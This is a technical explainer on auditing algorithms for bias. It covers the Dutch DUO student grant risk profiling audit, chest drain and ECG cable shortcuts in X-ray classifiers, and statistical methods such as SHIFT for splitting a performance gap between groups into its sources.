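score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

- **R₁** depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.
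- **R₂** depends on age and distance from the parents' address. It ranges from 120 points for students aged 15 to 18 in the same postcode as their parents to 5 points for students aged 25 or over who live more than 50 km away.
- **R₃** adds up to 30 points for some older students, based on discrepancies in age records and how long they have lived away from home.

A score of 60 or more meant high risk. For example, a 19-year-old who lived 5 to 10 km from their parents got 65 points for R₂. If R₃ was zero, the score was 78 in lower vocational education, 65 in higher professional education and 52 at university, so only the university student was not high risk. DUO staff then went through the students in order of score and chose by hand whom to check.

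In 2023, journalists reported that lawyers had represented 376 students accused of misusing the grant, and that 367 of them had a migration background. DUO then commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used the case to test whether clustering could point to the affected group without data on students' backgrounds. Several of the researchers work for the foundation.

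Their audit used no learned embedding or map. It represented each student as a row with three features: type of education, age group and distance from parents.

### Bias-aware hierarchical clustering

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya developed the clustering method for recommendation systems in *Bias-Aware Hierarchical Clustering for detecting the discriminated groups of users* (2021). Holstege and colleagues have their own version. The City of Amsterdam has also adapted the method to look for groups on which an algorithm makes many errors, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

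1. Put all the cases in one cluster and give each case a number m that measures its outcome. For the grants, m is 1 if the rule marked the student as high risk and 0 if it did not.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, choose the one in which m has the largest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two according to the features.
4. Keep the split if both halves reach a minimum size and at least one has an average m no lower than that of the original cluster.
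5. Repeat until there are no more clusters to try or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

If a share p of a cluster is high risk, the standard deviation of m is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. So the program next splits the cluster with the most even mix of high-risk and other students.

The outcome affects only which cluster is split. The split uses k-modes, a version of k-means for categories. A cluster's centre consists of the most common values, and a student's distance from the centre is the number of values that differ. Living in the same postcode as one's parents therefore counts as equally different from living 500 metres away and living 100 km away.

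The requirement on the average in step 4 never prevents a split, because a cluster's average always lies between the averages of the two parts it is split into. In practice, the minimum size determines when splitting stops. Holstege and colleagues tried minimums from 5,000 to 30,000 students and chose the one that gave the best-separated clusters. No group of fewer than 5,000 students could form its own cluster.

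### Adding a statistical check

The original method did not specify in detail how to test whether the clusters really differ. Holstege and colleagues added sample splitting. They found the clusters using 80% of the students, assigned each student in the other 20% to the cluster with the nearest centre, and compared high-risk rates only among this 20%. They used a χ² test, which compares the observed numbers of high-risk students with those expected if the rates were equal. They also applied the Bonferroni correction because they were testing several clusters.

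They checked these additions on 1,000 simulated datasets with no real differences in outcome between groups. Considerable differences appeared in the data used to find the clusters, but they disappeared in the held-out data. Even on held-out data, the test needed the Bonferroni correction to keep the false alarm rate within the intended 5%.

### Three clusters of students

The main analysis used data from 2014, the last year in which students in all types of education could receive the grant. The researchers left out 34,050 students whose risk was unknown, for instance because DUO did not know how far they lived from their parents. The method divided the remaining 214,599 into three clusters.

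| Cluster | Students | Marked high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, often living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students, often living near their parents |

In the held-out data, the high-risk rate was 49.5% in cluster 3 and 14.0% outside it. The difference was much smaller for cluster 2, with 18.9% inside and 20.8% outside, but it was still highly significant (p = 0.000002) because the test covered 42,920 students.

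It is not surprising that these differences are significant, since the risk score depends on the same features that define the clusters. In another simulation, Holstege and colleagues trained a model on data in which the true outcome was equally common in every cluster, and the model's predictions still often differed significantly between clusters. An alternative test avoided these false alarms by comparing the gap with gaps that arise after shuffling the true outcomes, but the researchers used the ordinary test for the grant data.

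A separate analysis of 38,976 students from 2019, most of them in vocational education, produced two clusters. The rule had marked 17% of students in the first cluster and 46% in the second as high risk. An estimated 14% of students in the first cluster and 36% in the second had a non-European migration background.

### Where the link to migration background came from

None of the three features records where a student or their parents were born. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the share of students with a non-European migration background for each combination of education, age and distance. A student has such a background if they or at least one of their parents was born outside Europe.

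Each of the 160 possible combinations belonged entirely to one cluster, so Holstege and colleagues could estimate a cluster's share by averaging the shares of its combinations, weighted by their numbers of students. For example, if a cluster contained 3,000 students from a combination with a share of 50% and 1,000 from one with a share of 10%, its overall share would be 40%.

Without these statistics, an auditor would have seen a high-risk cluster of mostly vocational students who lived near their parents. The auditor might have suspected a connection with migration background but could not have confirmed it from the clusters.

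### What the clustering did not show

The clustering partly recovered DUO's own rule. The rule gives more points to vocational students and to those who live near their parents, so these students formed a cluster with many high scores. The result would be more impressive if the method had worked with features the rule did not use.

The description of a cluster does not reliably show how the rule assigns points. Students aged 25 to 50 were overrepresented in cluster 3, but among students with the same education who live within 10 km of their parents, the rule always gives this age group fewer points than those aged 15 to 18. An auditor relying on the cluster description might wrongly conclude that being older raises the score.

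Cluster 3 contains only about 40% of the students marked high risk and about a third of the students with a non-European migration background. The much larger cluster 2 contains about 55% of the students marked high risk. An auditor who examined only cluster 3, the worst cluster, would miss most of both groups.

The three clusters probably understate the disparity too. If background made no difference within each cluster, the table's figures would imply that the rule marked about 28% of students with a non-European migration background and 18% of other students as high risk, a ratio of about 1.5. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which used the national statistics directly, found a ratio of 2.0 between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin.

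The largest disparity arose after the scoring, in a step that the clustering did not cover. Algorithm Audit found that staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students marked high risk, those with a non-European migration background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected for a check. The investigation found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. According to the investigation, work instructions, such as excluding student housing from home visits, can also cause such a disparity.

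The clustering also could not show whether the rule was accurate. Holstege and colleagues compared high-risk rates because DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students for misuse. Those students were not a random sample, since the risk score and manual selection had helped determine whom DUO checked. Algorithm Audit concluded that the available data could not show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. However, it found that students with a non-European migration background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a home visit that revealed no misuse.

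### From a disparity to unlawful discrimination

Holstege and colleagues say that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself. They see it as the starting point for an assessment by human experts, who have to consider the law and the context. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts reached a similar conclusion about fairness methods in general in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

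Under European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Holstege and colleagues explain that such a practice can still be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing misuse of grants could be a legitimate aim, so the case also depended on whether DUO had good reasons for its criteria.

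The evidence on this came from sources other than the clustering. DUO's internal investigation found that the statistical link between type of education and misuse was too weak to justify using type of education as a criterion, according to the government's answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for any of the three criteria and concluded that DUO had discriminated indirectly. A state commission also found that DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives to the algorithm, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

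In October 2024, a court ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully because the selection process was discriminatory. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), explains that DUO could not use the evidence in that case. In November 2024, the government decided to reverse all the fines and repayment demands from the risk-based checks.

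In April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm these decisions had caused. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out a compensation scheme expected to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. The scheme offers €500 to each of the roughly 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 who had to pay a fine or return money. Students who had misused the grant can also receive compensation, because the government assumes that DUO obtained the evidence unlawfully in every case.

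## Testing a suspected cause: chest drains in X-ray models

In the student grant case, the evidence about causes came from outside the clustering, whereas Olesen and colleagues used slices to find a suspected cause and then tested it. They wanted to know why models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays do better on one sex than the other. They traced much of the difference to chest drains, the tubes that let out air trapped around the lung.

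### A gap that balanced training data did not close

One obvious explanation is that the training data contain too few women. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. Models did worse on whichever sex was scarce in the training data. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

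But balancing the data did not make the results for men and women equal. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models on X-rays of men only, of women only and of equal numbers of both. On the NIH images, the models detected a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) better in men, even when trained only on women. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women.

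Some researchers suspected that breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed, caused the gap between the sexes. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. A physical difference between the sexes also wouldn't easily explain why the gap changes direction between datasets. When Weng and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of the training dataset. The cause therefore seemed to lie in the datasets, but they could not identify it.

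### From slices to a suspected cause

Olesen and colleagues trained the same kind of network on one image per patient, with equal numbers of men and women, and repeated the training on ten random splits of the data. They then searched for slices in four steps.

1. Take the output of the model's penultimate layer, just before the layer that calculates the final scores, as the embedding.
2. Shorten each embedding to 128 numbers with an extra layer, trained to predict the diagnosis.
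3. Cluster the patients with a collapsed lung and those without one separately, using a Gaussian mixture.
4. Rank the clusters by Brier score.

The extra layer turns an embedding x into a shorter list z:

z = σ(Wx + b)

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts W and b so that z is useful for the diagnosis. PCA would instead keep the directions with the most variance, even if the diagnosis didn't depend on them. If the model uses drains, training the supervised layer tends to preserve information about them. Adding this layer hardly changed the model's accuracy, and shortening the embeddings to ten numbers gave comparable results.

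The researchers chose the number of clusters that gave the lowest Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters estimated for the mixture, n is the number of cases and L is the likelihood of the data. Adding a cluster increases k, so it lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that increase.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability p and the true diagnosis y:

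Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A patient with a collapsed lung adds 0.01 to the sum if the model gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.64 if it gives 0.2. The score doesn't depend on a cut-off, and it can be calculated even when everyone in a cluster has the same diagnosis, whereas an AUROC requires patients with and without the disease.

To allow for chance, the researchers resampled each cluster's images many times and recalculated the score. They ranked clusters by the 2.5th percentile of these scores, the lower end of the 95% interval, and chose the cluster with the highest value as the worst. Suppose a cluster of 12 images has an average score of 0.50 and an interval from 0.25 to 0.75, while a cluster of 300 has an average of 0.40 and an interval from 0.36 to 0.44. The larger cluster counts as worse because 0.36 is higher than 0.25.

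Earlier studies had labelled drains in 3,543 NIH images, all of patients with a collapsed lung, and in 972 CheXpert images of patients with and without one. Olesen and colleagues kept these images out of training and used them to see what the slices contained. The best and worst slices differed in how many patients had drains and in which other illnesses the patients had.

The paper describes the drain pattern inconsistently. It reports that drains were unusually common in the worst slices of patients with a collapsed lung and unusually rare in the worst slices of patients without one. A model that uses drains as a sign of a collapsed lung should produce the opposite pattern. The paper's direct comparison of patients with and without drains found this opposite pattern, with worse Brier scores for patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain and for patients who had a drain but no collapsed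 lung. The sentence about the slices therefore probably swaps the two groups.

The model also gave patients with drains higher probabilities of disease, in both collections and both sexes, whether or not they had a collapsed lung. This supports the idea that it uses drains as a shortcut.

Other researchers already suspected this shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.94 for NIH patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on CheXpert. A drain is the standard treatment for a collapsed lung, so patients who have one have usually been diagnosed already. A model that relies on drains is therefore least reliable for patients with an undiagnosed collapsed lung, who need it most.

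### How a shortcut produces a gap between the sexes

Olesen and colleagues' new idea was that a shortcut unrelated to sex could produce a gap between men and women. This can happen if drains are more common in one sex, as they were in the labelled images.

| Collection | Diagnosis | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | Collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
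| CheXpert | No collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 60% in patients without one, regardless of sex. With the NIH percentages, its overall detection rates are

Men: 0.495 × 90% + 0.505 × 60% = 74.9%

Women: 0.428 × 90% + 0.572 × 60% = 72.8%

The model is equally likely to detect a collapsed lung in a man and a woman with the same drain status, yet its overall detection rate is about two percentage points higher for men. This gap is the difference in detection rates between patients with and without drains, multiplied by the difference in drain prevalence between men and women, or 30 points × 0.067. Even a model that detected every collapsed lung with a drain and none without one would have a gap of only 6.7 points. Drains alone could not explain a larger observed gap.

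On CheXpert, drains are about equally common in men and women with a collapsed lung, but among patients without one, they are more common in men. If the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 30% of unaffected patients with a drain and 10% of those without a drain, its false positive rate would be 14.6% for men and 12.9% for women. The same shortcut would favour men on the NIH images and women on CheXpert, which matches the reversal that Weng and colleagues could not explain. The match is incomplete because the study had no drain labels for NIH patients without a collapsed lung.

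A model that depends less on drains should have a smaller gap between the sexes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a medical image and text model, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. On the NIH images, its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and there was no notable difference between men and women.

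### Rebalancing the test set

Olesen and colleagues tested their explanation on CheXpert by measuring the AUROC for each sex on two test sets. The first had the natural distribution of drains. In the second, drains were equally common in men and women. One way to balance the drains is to leave out some patients. For example, if 230 of 1,000 men without a collapsed lung have a drain, leaving out 97 of the 230 lowers the share to 14.7%, the same as for women.

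The difference between the sexes was statistically significant with the natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not with drains balanced (p > 0.1). The researchers concluded that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

Rebalancing gives stronger evidence than the slices alone. The worst slice differs from the best in many ways, so an auditor who looks for an explanation will usually find one. Rebalancing tests a specific prediction that could have been wrong. If drains had nothing to do with the gap, making them equally common should have left it roughly unchanged.

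However, a non-significant difference may still be real. For example, the gap might be 2.0 points (standard error 0.5) before rebalancing and 1.0 point (standard error 0.7) afterwards. The p-values would be below 0.001 and about 0.15, consistent with the reported results, even though half the gap remained. If the two estimates were independent, the reduction of 1.0 point would have a standard error of 0.86, so it could easily be due to chance. A better test would estimate the reduction itself, with a confidence interval.

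The p-values also come from comparing ten results for men with ten for women, one from each random split. Because the researchers kept the labelled images out of the splits, they probably tested all ten models on much the same patients. If so, the p-values mainly reflect how consistent the gap is when the model is retrained, and are weaker evidence of whether it would appear in new patients.

Rebalancing by leaving out some patients with drains can also change other characteristics of the data. These patients may have a larger collapse that is easier to see, or they may be more seriously ill in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that the other illnesses in the slices are another possible explanation, which they did not test separately.

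The diagnoses may also be wrong. Weng and colleagues point out that the software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports can record "no change from previous" as "no finding". If a patient with a drain still had a collapsed lung, this error would make the model's correct answer look like a false alarm caused by the drain.

Olesen and colleagues also did not report a rebalancing test on the NIH images, where the gap was larger. The NIH patients without a collapsed lung had no drain labels. Software can supply these labels, but when Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, three showed a drain the software had missed. Olesen and colleagues used labels made by people, some without medical training, and the CheXpert labellers had discarded images they could not agree on.

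### ECG cables and a second lung condition

Olesen and colleagues repeated the search with models that detect atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. They looked through the best and worst slices and noticed that these differed in how many patients had electrocardiogram (ECG) cables on their chests. They then labelled 100 random images from each slice by hand.

| Diagnosis | Slice | Images with ECG cables |
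|---|---|---|
| No atelectasis | Worst | 95% |
| No atelectasis | Best | 10% |
| Atelectasis | Worst | 50% |
| Atelectasis | Best | 99% |

The model does badly on patients who have cables without atelectasis and very well on patients who have both, which suggests that it treats cables as a sign of the disease. But half the patients in the worst atelectasis slice had cables, so missing cables can't explain all of the model's failures there.

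The differences are far too large to be due to chance in sampling 100 images, but they are only associations, since patients who need heart monitoring may also be sicker or have their X-rays taken in a different position. The researchers did not report how common cables were in each sex or rebalance the test set. They identified a likely shortcut but did not show that it caused the gap between men and women in detecting atelectasis.

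The search let the researchers find the pattern with 400 labels, concentrated in the slices where the model did best and worst, without labelling an entire collection.

### Editing the drain out of an image

A more direct test changes the drain in an X-ray while keeping the patient the same. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator to add or remove a drain, limiting the edit to a small area, and then compares the model's predictions for the two versions. This resembles changing one concept in a concept model, but it works on an ordinary image classifier.

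The method was tested on three models, each trained on data in which a different proportion of the NIH patients with a collapsed lung had chest drains. The table shows how the edits changed the predicted probability of disease.

| Training patients with a collapsed lung who had a drain | Average size of change | After removing a drain | After adding a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
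| 75% | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| 50% | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The edits had the largest effect on the model with the most biased training data, as expected if the edits measure reliance on drains. Removing a drain had much less effect than adding one. The generator may not have removed every drain completely, so a small change after removal is weak evidence that a model ignores drains.

To test whether drains cause the gap between the sexes, a researcher could use an image generator to remove them from all the test images and compare the gap before and after. Unlike rebalancing, this would keep the same patients, with the same illnesses, in both tests. The main risk is that the generator has also learned that drains and collapsed lungs occur together, and removes signs of the disease along with the drain. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a free tool that instead adds signs of a disease to a real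 X-ray, so that researchers can check what a model responds to.

### Changing the model

A researcher can also make the model rely less on drains and then test it on the original, unbalanced images. If the gap between the sexes shrinks, the model's use of drains was probably part of the cause. A smaller gap after rebalancing the test set is weaker evidence, because the gap would also shrink if patients with drains were easier to diagnose for other reasons.

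Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, show that reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut may not require retraining the whole network. They trained a model on CheXpert data in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together. It had an AUROC of 0.995 on test patients who fitted this pattern and 0.23 on those who did not. The second score is worse than random guessing, so the model usually ranked patients with a drain and no collapsed lung above patients with a collapsed lung and no drain.

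They then adjusted the model's scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. A score r from a group where a share π of patients have the disease becomes

r′ = (r / π) / [r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π)]

when the new share is 50%. Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of patients without one have a collapsed lung. A score of 75% for a patient with a drain and a score of 25% for a patient without one both become 50%, because each score reflects only what is typical of the group.

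After a recalibration based on this principle, the AUROC was 0.73 both for patients who fitted the pattern and for those who did not. The network had therefore learned some real signs of a collapsed lung, but the drain dominated its scores. The test used only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen did not compare men and women, so the recalibration's effect on that gap is unknown.

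Removing a shortcut might not make the gap disappear. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent redesign a collapsed-lung model to rely less on drains. The partial correlation they used to measure this reliance fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The new model detected 68% of collapsed lungs without a drain and 55% of those with one. With the NIH drain percentages, those rates would make the detection rate about 0.9 percentage points higher for women than for men.

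### Do newer medical audits test causes?

Several audits from 2026 are better than Olesen and colleagues' at finding or naming groups, but they test the cause of an existing gap less directly.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino by combining embeddings of the X-ray, the radiologist's report and technical data about the image. The method describes a slice using words that are more common in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients with the same diagnosis.

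The researchers tested the method by planting weaknesses in new models. In one test, they trained a collapsed-lung model on data in which medical devices were more common in patients without the disease. The precision-at-10 was 0.57 with images alone and 0.64 with images and technical data, and the words the method returned included "tube" and "line". In another test, the planted weakness concerned X-rays taken from the front, but the method returned "portable". Portable machines usually take front views, so the word is a useful clue, but an auditor who hadn't planted the weakness could mistake it for the cause.

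Li and colleagues also use CAPRA, their method for estimating characteristics missing from the records, to train models. It gives more weight to characteristics, such as age, that it can estimate reliably and that are associated with large performance gaps. Combining it with five existing training methods on three datasets improved accuracy in the worst-performing group in 14 of 15 comparisons. The estimated groups can therefore be useful for training, but these results don't explain why the model failed on them. A gap between age groups could come from age itself, the severity of disease or the camera.

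*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. The model's AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much. To test whether the level of detail causes the errors, researchers would have to alter that detail in the same images and see whether the predictions change.

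Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a cause in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They found 15 groups across which the accuracy of a model that detects enlarged hearts ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Across groups based on recorded characteristics, its accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94.

The lowest figure needs careful interpretation because the clustering used the model's predictions. In that group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, and 61% of the patients had one. The method had grouped patients partly by their scores, so the low accuracy doesn't by itself point to a shared medical or technical cause.

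Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in the second-worst group. They used membership of this group as a label and retrained the model to do better on its worst group. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for patients with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. There were only 200 such images, so the improvement could be due to chance. The group also differed from the others in X-ray position and ethnicity, so the retraining did not isolate the effect of pacemakers. The researchers say their analysis does not establish what caused the gaps.

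## Splitting a performance gap into its sources

In the chest drain study, part of the performance gap between men and women probably arose because drains were more common in one sex. A gap can also arise when the model makes more errors on the same kind of case in one group than in another. An auditor who knows how much each source contributes has a better idea of what to repair.

### Two sources of a gap

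Suppose a model assesses two groups of patients, each with easy and hard cases.

| Group | Easy cases | Hard cases | Error rate, easy | Error rate, hard | Error rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 5% | 40% | 26% |

The performance gap is 16 percentage points. Part of it comes from the larger share of hard cases in group B. This is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the features, P(X), differs between the groups.

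The model also makes more errors on hard cases in group B than on hard cases in group A. This is outcome shift, which means that P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes among cases with the same features, differs between the groups. If a model always gives the same answer to cases with identical features, its error rate on those cases can differ between groups only if their outcomes differ.

### Why the order matters

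To split the gap, start with group A and change one thing at a time until it matches group B. Changing the mix of cases first gives an error rate of

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%

The mix therefore accounts for 10 points of the gap, and the higher error rate on hard cases adds the other 6. Changing the error rates first gives

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

Now the error rates account for only 2 points and the mix for 14.

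The two answers differ by 4 points because group B has 40 percentage points more hard cases and its error rate on these cases is 10 points higher (0.4 × 10 = 4). Those 4 points appear only when both changes are made, so they are assigned to whichever change comes second. Averaging the two orders assigns 12 points to the mix and 4 to the error rates, but this way of dividing the gap is only a convention.

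A claim that the mix "caused" 63% of the gap, or 88%, therefore means little unless the auditor states the order. Estimating what a particular repair would achieve is often more useful. Lowering the error rate on group B's hard cases to 30% would reduce group B's overall error rate by 6 points, while giving group B the same mix as group A would reduce it by 14. These reductions add up to 20 points, more than the whole gap, because either repair alone would remove the 4 shared points.

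The split also depends on which features the auditor has. Suppose the hard cases are either moderate, with an error rate of 20% in both groups, or severe, with an error rate of 50% in both. If two thirds of the hard cases in group A are moderate but only one third in group B, their average error rates are 30% and 40%, as in the table. Once the auditor records severity, all 16 points of the gap come from the mix of cases.

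### When the groups only partly overlap

If some kind of case occurs only in group B, nobody knows how well the model would do on such cases in group A. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates on a shared mix, which favours cases that are common in both groups. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of cases with features x in groups A and B, their share of this mix is proportional to

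p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

In the example, the shared mix is 64% easy and 36% hard. With this mix, the error rate would be 14% in group A and 17.6% in group B. The gap then has three parts:

- 4 points from moving group A to the shared mix,
- 3.6 points from the different error rates within the shared mix, and
- 8.4 points from moving to group B's own mix.

The mix now accounts for 12.4 points, which is between the two earlier answers. With many features, there are too many kinds of case to list, so the method trains a classifier to predict which group a case comes from. Cases that the classifier can't confidently place count as shared.

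Cai and colleagues designed the method to explain why a model does worse on new data than on its training data. For example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Each part of the gap suggests a different remedy. If the first part is large, developers can give more weight to the West Virginians who resemble people in Maryland. If the second is large, they may need new training data from Maryland or additional features. If the third is large, they can survey the kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia. The researchers acknowledge that the division between the first and third parts, which both come from differences in the mix of people, is somewhat arbitrary.

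### The hierarchical decomposition

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, also estimate which features contribute to a gap. Their method takes a model and labelled cases from two populations. The user divides the features into baseline features W, such as age and sex, and other features Z, such as diagnoses. The method then changes three things in a fixed order:

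1. the mix of baseline features,
2. the mix of other features among people with the same baseline features, and
3. the outcomes among people with the same features of both kinds.

The effects of these steps add up to the whole gap, and the method gives a confidence interval for each. It then examines how much each feature in Z contributes to the second and third effects. Let Δ be the change in performance among a set of similar people, and Δₛ the change predicted if only the features in the set s had shifted. The value of s is

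v(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

where E is an average over people in the second population. The value is 1 if a shift in s accounts for every change in performance, and 0 if it does no better than predicting no change. Each feature's score is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to v(s) over every order in which the features could enter. This removes the dependence on the order of the individual features, but not on the order of the three main steps.

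In one test, a model that predicts hospital readmission was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure. Covariate shift accounted for most of the drop. Nearly every feature had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages gave little guidance. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This was plausible, since more than 80% of the hospital's heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. There was not enough data to tell which diagnosis mattered more.

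In another test, a model trained to predict who has public health insurance in Nebraska was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana. Outcome shift was the main source of this gap, and annual income contributed most to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain why the same income has different implications in the two states.

### SHIFT

A performance gap between two populations may be much wider for some people than for others. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding the people most affected. It also takes a model and labelled cases from two populations, but it tests hypotheses instead of estimating the size of each contribution. The researchers chose to test hypotheses because answering a yes-or-no question often takes less data.

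The user sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, such as 5% of cases and 5 percentage points. The first stage tests two null hypotheses:

- Covariate shift does not worsen performance by more than the tolerance in any subgroup above the minimum size.
- Outcome shift does not worsen performance by more than the tolerance in any such subgroup.

SHIFT searches for a badly affected subgroup and tests it on held-out data. If it rejects a hypothesis, it describes the subgroup with simple rules and moves to the second stage. The null hypothesis in that stage is that a shift in a particular set of features explains the drop in every subgroup, within the tolerance. SHIFT lists the sets of features for which it can't reject this hypothesis.

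A feature can therefore get on the list because there is too little evidence to rule it out. In a small dataset, the list may include features unrelated to the drop, so an expert still has to check them.

#### Simulations

In one simulation, outcomes shifted only in a subgroup with about 8% of the cases, and overall accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of the simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests. When a feature shifted instead (a covariate shift), SHIFT detected it in 94% of datasets, compared with 0% and 46%. It was less reliable at identifying who was affected, with an accuracy of 74% for the outcome shift and 42% for the covariate shift.

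#### The insurance model

Singh and colleagues also compared Nebraska with Louisiana, using different samples. Accuracy fell by 13.7 percentage points overall and by 19.4 in a subgroup containing about half the people in Louisiana. SHIFT found large drops among people who were unemployed or whose parents were not in the labour force. However, it returned demographic features as the possible explanation, so the features that describe an affected group may differ from those that explain the drop.

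The earlier decomposition identified income as a contributor to outcome shift. It could not have identified age, sex or race because it treated them as baseline features. SHIFT tested five broad categories of features, with income in the employment category. Because the two methods tested different things, an auditor using only one could easily have reported its result as the only cause.

The researchers then updated the model's predictions only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic features. This raised the AUROC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining the model for everyone raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

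#### The readmission model

When Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of the second hospital's patients. SHIFT listed the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift.

The researchers checked the records and found that this number had been extracted by different methods in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. Finding and correcting a specific fault gives stronger evidence of a cause than the list alone.

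#### Comments about women

SHIFT can compare two groups in the same dataset instead of two places. In a test on online comments, a toxicity detector was 1.3 percentage points less accurate on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. SHIFT used 768-dimensional embeddings and found evidence of a subgroup in which covariate shift lowered accuracy by more than five points, but no evidence of outcome shift (p = 0.83).

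The second stage needs features with meaningful names, so SHIFT could not use the embeddings to explain the drop. The researchers read the comments with help from GPT-4o and found that those about women in this subgroup more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. They did not test whether these topics caused the errors.

### What the methods assume

The hierarchical decomposition and SHIFT both require overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the second population must also occur in the first. Cai and colleagues' method allows partial overlap, but its estimate of outcome shift then covers only the kinds of case found in both populations.

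When an auditor finds a slice by clustering and compares it with the rest of the data in the same embedding, few cases outside the cluster will resemble those inside. The comparison then gives little evidence about whether the model does worse on cases in the cluster than on similar cases outside it. The auditor can instead compare the groups on other features, such as age or severity of disease, if they overlap on those.

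None of the three methods needs a complete causal graph (a diagram of which features affect which others). But the hierarchical decomposition's feature scores assume a form of shift in which the features under examination influence the remaining ones. SHIFT instead tests whether the same form of covariate shift fits the data.

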